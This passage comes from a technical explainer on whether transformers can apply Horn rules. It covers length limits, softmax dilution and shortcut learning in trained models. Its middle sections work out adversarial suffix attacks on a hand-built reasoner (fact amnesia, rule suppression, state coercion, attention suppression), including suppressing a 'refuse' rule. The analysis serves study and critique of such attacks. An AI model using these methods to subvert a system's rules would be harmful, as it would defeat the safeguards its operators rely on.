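| Conditions per rule | Any number | At most 3 |
| Output | Every proof state | Whether one queried proposition follows |

The limit of L − 2 steps is consistent with the complexity bound, since a fixed network performs a fixed number of steps. But the reasoning layers in BERT all have the same weights, so a network could repeat one of them as often as needed. A transformer that reuses layers without writing out tokens is called a looped transformer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can perform in the same number of iterations. The hand-built reasoner resembles both, because it repeats one layer as a looped transformer does and adds each result to the input as chain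 of thought does.

Some rule sets don't need a separate layer for every step. If each rule has a single condition, the rules form a directed graph, and F follows from A if there is a path from A to F. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that doubles the path length it covers with every two layers. For example, it finds paths of length up to 8 by checking whether two paths of length up to 4 meet. By their count, 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 vertices and 80 layers for graphs with 2.1 billion. At one step per layer, 32 layers would cover only 30 steps. However, the doubling construction needs a lot of working space, with n³ padding tokens for n vertices.

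This method doesn't work for rules with several conditions. A path starts from one proposition, so a table of all pairs of propositions can record every shortcut. A rule such as C ∧ E → F starts from a set of propositions, so the table would have to cover the 2ⁿ subsets of n propositions. Other methods might avoid such a table, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows as a power of log n can't solve Horn satisfiability unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most researchers doubt that P = NC, as they doubt that TC0 = P.

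### The length budget

Depth matters for the hand-built reasoner only because each step counts toward the length limit, N_max. If N_max is 1,000 and the prompt has 900 rules, there is room for 99 steps. Since r rules allow at most r steps that change the state, N_max = 2r + 1 is always enough to complete the derivation. The crafting example has four rules and needs three steps, so N_max = 8 is enough.

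Old state rows take up much of this limit, but they are no longer needed because each proof state contains all the earlier ones. Deleting them after each pass would keep the input at r + 1 rows and remove the limit on the number of steps, without changing the result. Xue and colleagues keep the old rows to match the way a language model extends its text.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) analyzes a general method of this kind, in which the model periodically writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The context it needs then grows with the memory the computation uses instead of with its running time.

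### Valid padding that breaks the layer

The limit on the number of rules is harder to avoid because μ and λ are fixed in advance. If only one rule supports a new conclusion, that conclusion gets a value of about μ/m, where m is the number of rows that score 0, and it disappears once this value falls to 1/3.

Repeating known facts is enough to cause this. In the crafting example, extra copies of the row for the facts {A, D} do not change the logical problem, but each copy scores 0 and takes a share of the attention. The following first-pass values, with μ = 8 and λ = 6, come from applying the formula; Xue and colleagues do not report this example.

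| Extra copies | Total rows | m | Value for B (wool) | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 2.66 | 1 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 13 | 18 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 27 | 25 | 0.32 | 0 |

When μ is 8, the condition μ ≥ 2N/3 guarantees correct results for prompts of up to 12 rows. With 13 extra copies, the output for B is neither 0 nor 1. The second pass raises B to about 1.2, so the model derives the wool one step late.

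With 22 copies, it is never derived. The stick, E, also gets 0.32, so the output is {A, D}, the same state as before. The next pass adds another row that scores 0, which lowers both values to 0.31. The run is monotone and sound but not maximal, and a user who stops when the state no longer changes would wrongly conclude that nothing can be made from a sheep or a log.

The same thing happens for any fixed μ once m reaches 3μ. Only rows with satisfied conditions count towards m, so a long list of recipes the player has no materials for would not dilute the conclusions in this way.

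Such a list can cause the opposite error if λ is too small. Suppose the player has a sheep but no log, and the prompt contains the rule D → E 100 times. Each copy has one unmet condition and scores −6, so its weight is tiny. But together the copies give E a value of 0.88, which the layer rounds to 1. The player now has a stick without ever having had a log, and gets a fishing rod two passes later. This run is unsound, even though every row is a valid rule or state.

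Neither example contradicts the theorem, because both exceed the length for which these weights are correct.

### Is a length limit unavoidable?

Softmax attention spreads out as inputs grow, both in this construction and in trained networks. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if attention scores never differ by more than δ, no item among N can have a weight above e^δ/N. Such a δ exists for any transformer with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, so every weight must approach zero as the input grows. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out when they gave it more items.

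They measured an average δ of 5.69 across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. By their formula, a head with that δ can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention.

Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature as a remedy, which sharpens attention while the model is running by increasing the differences between scores. In the hand-built reasoner, this would have the same effect as a larger λ. It would prevent the unearned stick, because the 100 inapplicable copies would lose their weight, but it would not bring back the missing wool, because the 22 copies of the facts tie with the rule A → B at a score of 0.

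Zhang and colleagues' design avoids this dilution. Each condition looks up a truth value, and if 23 matching rows all hold the value 1, their average is still 1. Only rows that don't match can distort it, and a larger score gap suppresses those. The wool goes missing because Xue and colleagues' construction collects all the conclusions in one weighted average and then has to detect a single contribution to it, which isn't the only way to apply Horn rules with softmax attention.

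A limit on length is nevertheless common in such constructions. Brösamle and Eckstein explain that the gaps between attention scores in earlier hard-attention constructions shrink polynomially with length, so the scaling factor for softmax has to grow polynomially. They keep the gaps wide and let the network's depth and width grow logarithmically instead. They estimate that rounding attention weights and activations to the 16-bit format bfloat16 does no harm up to contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens.

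The hand-built reasoner would do much worse under the same rounding. With μ = 2N/3, its feedforward block may have to recover a difference of 1 between two numbers close to 2N, and bfloat16 can't represent some whole numbers above 256, so errors would appear within a few hundred rows.

A single set of weights can in principle work for inputs of every length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with chain of thought can carry out any computation if they have a relative positional encoding, which represents the distances between tokens. The proof uses a formal language based on counting, so it doesn't need attention to single out one item from a growing number. Horn inference is a computation, so some fixed transformer can perform it at any length, which rules out a general impossibility theorem. The proof doesn't provide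 a practical reasoner, however. According to Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, the number of written steps grows exponentially with the computation's running time, and the required precision grows in proportion to it.

### Rules with "for all"

The construction uses propositional logic, so it can't express quantifiers such as "for all" and "there exists", even with unlimited length. It can't directly encode a rule such as "for all x, y and z, if x is an ancestor of y and y is an ancestor of z, then x is an ancestor of z".

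If there are finitely many named objects, one can replace the rule with all its instances. For 100 people, that means 10,000 propositions of the form "x is an ancestor of y" and a million rules. The embeddings would need at least 20,000 entries, and N_max would have to exceed a million. Forward chaining would still stop, because there are finitely many propositions.

That guarantee no longer holds if a rule can keep introducing new objects. Suppose the player can make a box containing any item they have, and a box is itself an item. Starting from a sheep, the first step gives a boxed sheep, the second gives a box containing the boxed sheep, and so on. If the player starts with finitely many items, each step adds only finitely many facts, but no state is ever final. The rule "for every whole number x, x is less than x + 1" makes even a single step infinite, because Apply would have to add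 a fact for every whole number at once.

Xue and colleagues therefore restrict Apply to propositional rules. A reasoner for quantified rules would have to choose which instances to apply and in what order, whereas Apply avoids that choice by applying everything at once. It would also lack a general test for when to stop, because no algorithm can decide for every set of quantified Horn rules whether a given statement follows.

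## How do crafted inputs make the hand-built reasoner go wrong?

The hand-built reasoner replaces "or" with a sum, so a row with a negative entry subtracts from the conclusions of other rows, which no Horn rule can do. From this, Xue and colleagues derive three attacks that each add two rows to the input. The added rows can make the layer drop a fact, skip a rule or output a state the attacker chooses.

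The calculations below use the crafting example with μ = 8 and λ = 6. With these constants, the layer is provably correct on any input of up to 12 rows that encode rules and states in 0s and 1s. The attacked inputs have fewer than 12 rows, so these failures, unlike those caused by padding, do not come from exceeding the length limit.

### The attack problem

The attacker knows the rules, the facts and the reasoner, and may append p rows of any real numbers to the encoded prompt. The attack succeeds if the resulting sequence of states starts from Φ, the original set of facts, but violates monotonicity, maximality or soundness with respect to the original rules and facts.

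Without this last condition, the problem would be trivial, because the layer takes its current state from the last row. An attacker could put {F} there, and the run would start with a fishing rod that the prompt never mentioned. Because of the condition, all three attacks end with a copy of the fact row, (**0**, Φ), with the harmful row just before it.

In the crafting example, the attacked input has seven rows: the four rules, the facts, the harmful row and the facts again. In the first pass, the rules A → B and D → E and both fact rows score 0. The harmful row also scores 0 in each attack, because its condition is either empty or D. So m = 5, and each of these five rows contributes μ/m = 1.6 times its second half. Before the harmful row's contribution, A and D have a value of 1 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 4.2, and B and E have 1.6. The attacker has to move the right values across the rounding thresholds,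 1/3 and 2/3.

The following table gives the values just before rounding. A letter in the second column stands for the vector with a single 1 in that letter's place.

| Attack | Harmful row | A | B | C | D | E | F | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | (**0**, −3A) | −0.60 | 1.60 | 0.004 | 4.20 | 1.60 | 0.00001 | {B, D, E} |
| Rule suppression | (D, −E) | 4.20 | 1.60 | 0.004 | 4.20 | 0 | 0.00001 | {A, B, D} |
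| State coercion | (**0**, 3F − 3(A + B + C + D + E)) | −0.60 | −3.20 | −4.79 | −0.60 | −3.20 | 4.80 | {F} |

The correct next state is {A, B, D, E}.

### Fact amnesia

To delete a set of known facts δ, the attacker adds the row (**0**, −κδ) for some positive number κ. The condition **0** is empty, so the row always applies. Read as a rule, it would mean "whatever the known facts are, remove δ".

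For δ = {A}, the value of A is 4.2 − 1.6κ. The attack has no effect when κ is below about 2.21. Between about 2.21 and 2.42, the layer's output for A lies between 0 and 1. At about 2.42, the value of A falls to 1/3, and the layer outputs 0 for A at that κ and above. The other propositions keep their values, so the player loses the sheep but still gets the wool and the stick.

Xue and colleagues only say that κ must be "sufficiently large". The formula from the construction gives the exact size. If c of the applicable rows assert a known fact, its value under attack is 1 + (μ/m)(c − κ), which is at most 1/3 when

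κ ≥ c + 2m/(3μ)

Here c = 2, because both fact rows assert A. An attacker can avoid counting rows by setting κ = N, the total number of rows. The harmful row then gets at least 1/N of the attention, leaving at most 1 − 1/N for the other rows. The value is therefore at most 1 + μ(1 − 1/N) − μ = 1 − μ/N, which is no more than 1/3 because the construction requires μ ≥ 2N/3.

An attack can also repeat a row instead of using large numbers. Three copies of the row (**0**, −A) raise m to 7 and give A a value of 1 + (8/7)(2 − 3), or about −0.14. Repetition is useful against networks with layer normalization, which shrinks large entries.

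The theorem covers only the first step, but the attack keeps working in later steps of the example. With κ = 3, the states are {B, D, E}, then {B, C, D, E}, then {B, C, D, E, F}. The two fact rows assert A again in every pass, so A would return if the harmful row were removed. The player still gets the fishing rod because the sheep had already supplied the wool before the layer dropped the sheep from the state.

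The same kind of row does more damage when it targets something the player doesn't have yet. With (**0**, −3B), the player never gets the wool, and so never gets the string or the fishing rod, and the run stops at {A, D, E}. This run is monotone because no known proposition drops out, but it isn't maximal because A → B never takes effect. Such a row therefore causes amnesia if its target is already in the state and suppression if it isn't. If the target is a known fact that an applicable rule also concludes, deleting it violates both monotonicity and maximality.

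The attack also explains the ReLU(−x) unit in the feedforward block. The unit is unnecessary for inputs made of 0s and 1s, but here it turns −0.60 into 0. Without it, the layer would output −0.60 for A, and the next state row would have a negative entry.

### Rule suppression

The attacker suppresses a rule (α, β) by adding the row (α, −β). Both rows have the same condition, so they get the same score and attention weight in every pass. Their contributions cancel exactly for any values of μ and λ.

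In the example, the row (D, −E) gives the stick a value of 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, so the next state is {A, B, D}. The state after that is {A, B, C, D}, and then nothing changes. The player has string but no stick, so they can't get the fishing rod. If D → E had been skipped only once, the player would still have got the rod, but the harmful row stays in the input and cancels the rule in each pass.

The suppressed rule doesn't have to apply at the start. A row (CE, −F), whose condition is C and E together, has almost no weight until the player has both string and a stick. The row then gets the same weight as the rule C ∧ E → F and cancels it. The run is correct up to that point, so checking only the first two steps would reveal no error.

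The attack fails if another applicable rule has the same conclusion. Suppose the prompt also contains A → E. Six rows now score 0, and the value of E is (8/6)(1 + 1 − 1), or about 1.33, so the layer adds the stick and the step is maximal. A stronger row, (D, −2E), would cancel both contributions. It can't suppress only D → E, because the state records whether the player has a stick but not which recipe produced it.

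This case shows that the printed theorem is vacuously true, because no rule can meet its conditions. The formal version requires a rule (α, β) with α ⊆ Φ and β \ Apply[Γ](Φ) ≠ ∅, where the backslash means "without". In words, the rule must apply, and its conclusion must contain something absent from the correct next state. But the correct next state contains the conclusion of every applicable rule.

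The first version of the paper, from June 2024, suggests what the condition should have been. There, Xue and colleagues require that β contain propositions not known in Φ. That excludes rules whose conclusions are already in the state, which cancellation could not remove. It doesn't exclude the second recipe for a stick, though. The main text of the published version adds that the rules must be unique, but D → E and A → E are two different rules, so this doesn't help. A condition that covers both cases is

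β \ Apply[Γ without (α, β)](Φ) ≠ ∅

This means the rule must add something that neither the facts nor the other rules supply at that step. The cancellation argument is correct if this condition holds and there are no duplicate rules.

The formal theorem also requires a "sufficiently large κ", although its suffix contains no κ. The phrase fits the first version, which used a different row to suppress rules.

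### State coercion

To force a target state s\*, the attacker adds the row (**0**, κ(2s\* − **1**)). The second part is +κ for every proposition in the target and −κ for every other proposition. With s\* = {F} and κ = 3, the harmful row adds 4.8 to F and subtracts 4.8 from everything else. The largest value it must cancel is 4.2, for A and D, so the next state is {F}, meaning the player has only a fishing rod.

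The lower limit for κ is again about 2.42, because removing A and D requires the largest κ. Adding F alone would require only 1.6κ ≥ 2/3, or κ of at least about 0.42. Setting κ = N is also always enough here. The harmful row then depends only on the target and the number of rows, so the same row forces {F} on any prompt of that length, whatever its rules. The attacker still has to know the facts to restate them in the last row.

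The theorem's conclusion, that the run is unsound for any target other than Apply[Γ](Φ), is too strong. A step is sound exactly when the new state is a subset of Apply applied to the old one. If the target is {A, B, D}, the layer outputs that set, and the step is sound because every proposition in it has support, but it is not maximal. With the empty target, the step is trivially sound, though in the example it is neither monotone nor maximal. For the theorem to be true, the target must contain something outside Apply[Γ](Φ). The attack works for all targets, and any target other than the correct state breaks at least one of the three properties.

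In the example, the layer stays at {F} in every later pass, because the harmful row keeps pushing towards the same target. Xue and colleagues illustrate the attack with a run from {A, D} to {F} and then to {B, C, E}. Their two-row suffix can't produce the second step, but adding a third row makes it possible. This row's condition is F, and its second half has +5 for B, C and E and −5 for A, D and F. In the first pass, the player has no fishing rod, so the row has almost no weight. In the second pass, it scores 0, raises B, C and E to about 3.2 and lowers F to −0.6. An attacker can thus write a small program into the suffix, using conditions to control when each row takes effect.

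### Taking attention away from a rule

Cancelling works on the values that attention adds up. An attacker can also target the attention weights by adding a row with such a high score that little weight is left for the other rows. DebugML describes rule suppression mainly this way, as a search for a suffix that minimizes attention on the targeted rule.

In the first version of the paper, Xue and colleagues used this mechanism against the hand-built reasoner. To suppress the rule (α, β), they added a row with an empty conclusion and the "condition" α − κ(**1** − α), which has −κ wherever α has 0. The layer counts missing conditions with a minus sign, so a negative condition for an unknown proposition raises the score. For D → E with κ = 1, the four unknown propositions B, C, E and F give the row a score of 6 · 4 = 24, while the applicable rules score 0. Every other row gets a weight of about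 4 · 10⁻¹¹.

This suppresses D → E, but it also suppresses A → B, so the state stays at {A, D}. A single row now has the same effect as the 22 extra copies of the facts.

DebugML adds that the suffix must draw attention away from the targeted rule only. In a layer with one attention head, no suffix can do this through attention alone. The ratio between the attention weights of two rules is exp(z₁ − z₂), where the scores z₁ and z₂ depend only on the two rules and the last row. The last row has to remain (**0**, Φ), so adding rows reduces the weights of all the existing rows by the same factor. To suppress only one rule, the attacker has to use the conclusion half of the row. A deeper network is less restricted, since the suffix can change the embedding at the last position in one layer and therefore the query in the next.

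The published version has a more general result, the attention suppression theorem, meant for trained networks as well. It splits the product of the query and key matrices, QKᵀ, into four n × n blocks:

QKᵀ = [ M_aa  M_ab ; M_ba  M_bb ]

The index a refers to the condition half of a row and b to the conclusion half. The theorem assumes that M_ab is non-singular, which means that it has an inverse. For every rule γ = (α, β), it then claims that there is a row γ_atk = (α_atk, −β) with

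γ_atkᵀ QKᵀ z > γᵀ QKᵀ z

for any non-zero state z = (**0**, s). The attacker keeps the cancelling conclusion −β and adjusts the condition to raise the score.

The order of the quantifiers matters here. In the proof, Xue and colleagues take a state s and choose an α_atk that satisfies the inequality for it. That would allow a different row for each state, whereas an attacker has to fix the suffix before the run begins. Fortunately for the theorem, one choice works for all states:

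α_atk = α + (M_abᵀ)⁻¹(2M_bbᵀβ + c**1**), with any c > 0

With this substitution, the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by c times the number of known propositions. This difference is positive for every non-zero state, so the theorem is true as a statement about matrices.

It is less clear that the inequality is about the right attention scores. In the definition of the layer, the row that gathers information stands to the left of QKᵀ, and the row it attends to stands to the right. The score that the state row gives to a rule is therefore

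zᵀ QKᵀ γ = s·M_ba α + s·M_bb β

plus a term from the query bias. The theorem has the two rows the other way round, so it compares the scores that rules would give to the state. A causal model never uses those scores, because the rules come before the state, and this layer discards the outputs at the rule rows anyway. The relevant block is M_ba, as the appendix confirms. It sets M_ba to λ times the identity matrix and M_ab to zero, and Xue and colleagues point out there that M_ab could be anything without affecting the reasoner. Whether M_ab has an inverse therefore has no bearing on the attack.

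The repair is to assume that M_ba is non-singular and choose α_atk = α + M_ba⁻¹(2M_bb β + c**1**). If there is no query bias, the harmful row then outscores the target by the same margin as before.

The theorem also leaves out the bias, which matters in the hand-built layer. The bias makes a row's score depend on which propositions are missing, so adding a positive amount to every entry of its condition lowers the score. The attacker therefore has to subtract. A row with condition α − ε**1** outscores the rule by λε times the number of unknown propositions, so the attack works in every state where at least one proposition is unknown. Once all of them are known, all rows tie at 0, but there is nothing left to suppress.

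The paper says that its cancelling row does not exploit attention suppression because it is designed for a sparsely constructed reasoner. With the correct block, that reasoner is open to attention suppression too, since λ times the identity matrix has an inverse. Here is what happens to D → E in the first pass if the harmful row is (D − ε**1**, −E):

| ε | Score of the harmful row | Its attention weight | B (wool) | E (stick) | Next state |
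|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0 | {A, B, D} |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 1.09 | −2.53 | {A, B, D} |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −7.68 | {A, D} |

With ε = 0.05, the harmful row has about 3.3 times the weight of each applicable rule. It removes the stick even if the prompt also contains A → E, but the player still gets the wool. With ε = 0.2, the harmful row takes so much attention that the player doesn't get the wool either.

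The theorem guarantees only that the harmful row gets more attention than the target, so −β outweighs β when the layer adds up the values. If the two scores are nearly equal, the target's weight hardly changes. The attack therefore still depends on cancellation, which the higher score makes more reliable. To take most of the attention away from a rule, an attacker needs a large gap between the scores. A large c provides that gap, but it also takes attention away from every other rule.

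Xue and colleagues consider the non-singularity assumption mild, because the query-key matrices of trained networks are usually only approximately low-rank. But the inverse of a nearly singular matrix has very large entries, so α_atk may need very large entries too. With layer normalization, such a row could lose much of its effect.

### Do the attacks depend on negative entries?

Negative numbers appear in every harmful row above but in no rule or fact. So one could object that the attacks give the layer inputs it was never built to handle, like applying the wrong voltage to a pocket calculator.

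The correctness theorem covers every input of 0s and 1s within the length limit, including inputs chosen by an attacker. If an attacker adds rows of 0s and 1s, the layer applies the enlarged set of rules exactly. The network is therefore safe against attackers who can only add rules and facts, as long as the total stays within the limit and we accept their additions as premises.

Within the length limit, amnesia and suppression require negative entries. Allowing fractions and large positive numbers wouldn't be enough either. If every added row has only non-negative entries, it can't subtract anything, so a known proposition keeps a value of at least 1 and the run is monotone. An added row's score also can't exceed 0, because the state vector minus **1** has no positive entries. Each applicable rule therefore keeps a weight of at least 1/N and contributes at least μ/N ≥ 2/3, so the run is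 maximal.

An attack on soundness instead uses a rule with an enormous conclusion, such as the row (C, 1000F). The player has no string, so the row has a weight of only about 0.0006, but multiplying that by 8 and by 1,000 gives F a value of almost 5. The layer therefore adds the fishing rod although the condition is false. An attacker who is allowed to add ordinary facts gains little from this trick, since the row (**0**, F) has the same result.

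In the first version of their paper, Xue and colleagues answered the objection by noting that their attacks operate in the embedding space. A language model may not use all of that space when it reasons, so they considered it "not implausible" that some tokens' embeddings act like negative values. In the published version, they add that binary vectors may approximate the relevant parts of the space well, citing their linear classifiers on GPT-2 as evidence. They still call the existence of suitable tokens a simplifying assumption.

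The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A language model's embeddings are vectors of real numbers, and nothing in the architecture keeps them positive. If one direction represents "the player has wool", vectors also exist that point the opposite way. The classifiers use the sign of their output to decide whether a proposition holds, so an unknown proposition has a negative output. But this sign is relative to a learned threshold, so a negative output may only mean that there is no evidence for wool, whereas the attacks need an embedding that cancels evidence elsewhere in the prompt. The classifiers can't distinguish these cases because they only take embeddings as input and don't measure how the next layer combines them.

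A second restriction is that someone who types a prompt can only choose tokens, so a direction that cancels wool is useful to them only if some sequence of tokens comes close to it. Finding out whether such sequences exist for a given language model takes experiments.

The theorems concern one family of weights, so they don't show that every small transformer capable of Horn inference is vulnerable. Within that family, the attacks work for all the alternative query and key matrices that the appendix permits, because these give the last row the same attention scores. The model is vulnerable because it passes the conclusions through a linear map and then adds them, with no step in between that could discard a negative entry. A different design might include such a step.

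### Corrupted inference and injected premises

The attack problem defines soundness relative to the original premises, so a run can count as unsound even when the layer has made no mistake. For example, if an attacker adds the valid row (**0**, F), the first pass gives {A, B, D, E, F}, as would a program that applied Horn rules perfectly to the enlarged prompt.

In Horn logic, extra premises never remove conclusions, and this monotonicity makes it possible to tell an accepted premise from a failed inference. If the output lacks any proposition in the correct next state, the inference failed. If the output contains the whole correct state plus extra propositions, a faithful reasoner would have produced the same output had those propositions been added as facts.

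By this test, fact amnesia and rule suppression are always failures of inference. Fact amnesia removes the sheep and rule suppression removes the stick, and adding a recipe or starting item could not remove either. State coercion is only sometimes a failure. Forcing {F} is a failure because it removes four propositions that should be there, but forcing {A, B, D, E, F} with the same method gives exactly what the layer would output if someone had added F as a fact, so it is not a failure.

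For that last target, the two cases differ only in their input. The coercion row has the entry −κ for the string C, while the row for the fact F contains only 0s and a single 1. The resulting states alone don't show whether the attacker manipulated the arithmetic or made a claim that the layer accepted. A reasoner that resists the manipulation would still accept the claim, unless it could also identify whose statements to treat as premises.

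If a faithful reasoner is given the rule "if the user asks about building bombs, then refuse", no additional rule or fact can remove "refuse" from its proof state once the user has asked. An attacker could add a premise that leads to "answer", but the state would then contain both "refuse" and "answer", because Horn rules of this form can't express that the two exclude each other. The program that acts on the state would have to choose between them. To keep "refuse" out of the state, the attacker has to make the inference fail, for example by suppressing the rule.

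## Do transformers learn to apply Horn rules from examples?

Transformers can learn to answer Horn-rule problems almost perfectly, but their accuracy often depends on how researchers sample the problems. Unlike the hand-built reasoner, a trained network may answer most of the sampled problems correctly without applying the rules. In the crafting example, it could learn to answer "yes, you can make it" whenever the prompt contains many recipes. This is called shortcut learning, and researchers can detect it by testing the network on problems where the shortcut and the rules give different answers.

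### High scores on rules written in English

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) ran what they believe was the first systematic study of transformers reasoning with explicitly stated rules. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to judge whether a statement is true given facts such as "Bob is big" and rules such as "Big people are rough", and named the trained models RuleTakers. A program generated each problem at random, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. The rules go somewhat beyond propositional Horn rules because they may contain a variable and the word "not". Any statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

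On new problems that needed no more inference steps than those in training, the models were right at least 99% of the time. Clark and colleagues also asked questions that needed more steps than any in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps needed | Trained on up to 1 step | Trained on up to 2 steps | Trained on up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
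| 1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

The model in the last column appears to have learned a general procedure, because its accuracy hardly falls at depths 4 and 5. The model trained on single steps clearly did not. Its 12% accuracy at depth 5 is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so its errors are systematic. They are consistent with treating anything more than one step away as unprovable, which would lead the model to wrongly label a deep conclusion false and its negation true.

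Two further tests support the more favourable reading. The models scored above 90% on five of six variants of rule sets that other people had written by hand. For over 70% of the questions, they also identified exactly the facts on which the answer depended. Still, Clark and colleagues claimed only that transformers can emulate the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the models reason. The deeper questions came from the same random generator as the training questions, so a shortcut that works for this generator could also have worked on them.

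### Same problems, different sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility with SimpleLogic, the set of problems for which they had constructed correct BERT weights by hand. They sampled problems from it in more than one way. Rule-priority sampling draws facts and rules at random, then computes whether the query, the proposition being tested, follows from them. Label-priority sampling first decides which propositions will be true and arranges them in levels, then draws rules that fit this decision, and finally adds random rules as distractors.

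BERT reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems from the sampler used in training but failed to generalize to problems from another sampler, which differed only in how often it produced each problem. Applying the rules correctly gives the right answer regardless of how a problem was sampled, so BERT had not learned to do this. TechTalks' *Large language models have a reasoning problem* (2022) points out that this differs from the usual failure on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data covered the whole problem space.

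Vompa and Tammet later used the same samplers to train a small, eight-layer transformer from scratch, with no special measures against shortcuts. On problems of up to six steps, it correctly answered 87.9% of those from the rule-priority sampler, which it had trained on, and 56.8% of those from the label-priority sampler. Half the test problems have the answer "yes", so the second figure is close to what guessing would score.

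Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that BERT had learned statistical features, properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. A simple example is the number of rules. Because Horn logic is monotonic, adding a rule can make a proposition provable but never unprovable. A player with fifty recipes can therefore usually make more than a player with five, and someone who only counts the recipes can guess better than chance whether a player can make a given item.

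Vompa and Tammet measured several such correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship between the feature and the answer:

| Feature | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |

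Some of these correlations nearly vanish or change sign between samplers. A query that occurs often is probably provable under rule-priority sampling, but under label-priority sampling its frequency is uninformative or slightly misleading. A network that relies on this frequency will do well on one test and badly on the other, even though the logic is the same.

### Why nobody can simply remove the shortcuts

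One remedy is to balance the training data so that no feature predicts the answer. This is often possible for a single feature. For example, if the data has as many provable as unprovable queries for each number of rules, the number of rules no longer predicts the answer.

But balancing one statistical feature leaves the others in the data, and balancing them all together is much harder. With up to 120 rules and 30 facts, the two counts alone can combine in 121 × 31 = 3,751 ways, and each further feature multiplies that number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the statistical features jointly is infeasible, since they can be countless and extremely complicated.

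Some of these features logically determine the answer. If a problem has no facts and every rule has at least one condition, nothing is provable and the answer is always "no", so no sampler can balance "yes" and "no" answers among such problems. The same is true when the query is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. Leaving these cases out would prevent the network from seeing some of the easiest valid inferences.

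As predictive features become more elaborate, they get closer to the correct procedure. Checking whether the query is within two steps of the facts is a shortcut that gives the right answer to every shallow problem, and checking whether it is within 30 steps gives the right answer to every problem with 30 propositions. Removing predictive features has no natural stopping point, because the answer is itself a property of the problem.

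### A one-layer network trained on proof states

Xue and colleagues trained networks much closer to their theoretical construction. They reduced GPT-2 to one layer with one attention head, removed the positional encoding and gave it rules and proof states as rows of 0s and 1s. Unlike the hand-built reasoner, these networks kept layer normalization. Training used 8,192 steps of 512 examples each, or about 4.2 million examples counting any repeats, and took about an hour on one graphics card.

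Each example had 32 rules. Six of them always followed the same pattern (the letters here no longer stand for crafting items):

A → B,  A → C,  A → D,  B ∧ C → E,  C ∧ D → F,  E ∧ F → G

The only starting fact was always A. The correct states after it were {A, B, C, D}, then {A, B, C, D, E, F}, then {A, B, C, D, E, F, G}. The other 26 rules had random conditions and conclusions, but none ever applied because each also required an eighth proposition, H, which never became true.

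When the embedding dimension d was at least 2n, the size used in the hand-built reasoner, the median accuracy of five training runs was consistently high for three steps, even though every digit had to be right. Accuracy began to fall when d was below 2n. Training can therefore find weights that do well on this task when d is at least 2n.

However, the task covers a small part of Horn inference. Every derivation has the same shape, starts from one fact and ends after three steps. The difference between "and" and "or" also never matters in the six fixed rules. At every step, the state contains either both conditions of a two-condition rule or neither, so a network that applied the rule as soon as one condition held would produce the same states.

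The other 26 rules make the test harder because a random rule must not apply even when some of its conditions are met. But they all lack H, so if H is always the same digit, a network could reject them by checking that digit alone. The appendix describes A to H as "a sample" of the n propositions, which could mean one choice for the whole data set or a new choice for each example. With a single choice, the correct output would also be the same every time, and the network could memorize it. The drop in accuracy at dimensions below 2n is evidence against a single choice, because a fixed output should be easy to learn at any dimension.

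Xue and colleagues used a fixed pattern because independently sampled rules rarely produce an interesting sequence of states. Vompa and Tammet confirm this difficulty, finding that the number of provable queries in randomly generated rule sets falls exponentially with proof depth. A stronger test could keep the pattern but change one part of it, for example by deleting B ∧ C → E. A faithful reasoner should then still derive F, but not E or G.

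The accuracy results also don't establish 2n as a lower bound, although Xue and colleagues say the results demonstrate the "tightness" of the theorem. Training can fail to find suitable weights within its budget even when they exist. A simple counting argument gives only half the claimed bound. If n linear classifiers each read one binary digit from a vector with d entries, they must separate all 2ⁿ possible states, which requires d ≥ n. Raising this bound to 2n would require a proof that no one-layer network can store conditions and conclusions more compactly.

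The figure 2n also depends on how the input represents the rules. Vompa and Tammet give each proposition in a rule its own position instead of putting the whole rule into one vector. With their vocabulary of 150 propositions, 2n would be 300, but their eight-layer networks reached about 95% on rule-priority problems of depth 5 using vectors of 128 entries.

### Training against shortcuts

Since nobody can remove all the statistical features, Vompa and Tammet tried to make them less useful and the correct procedure easier to learn. Their standard network has eight layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 entries. They add feedforward blocks only in a separate experiment. Labels in the input mark each proposition as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, which removes much of the need for parsing. The training problems come from rule-priority sampling, with up to 30 propositions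 and proofs of up to six steps.

They first balanced the data by depth, which is the number of forward-chaining steps until the query appears or, if the query is unprovable, until nothing new follows. Otherwise, unprovable problems tend to be shallow, and the network can use depth as a clue to the answer. They then added three measures.

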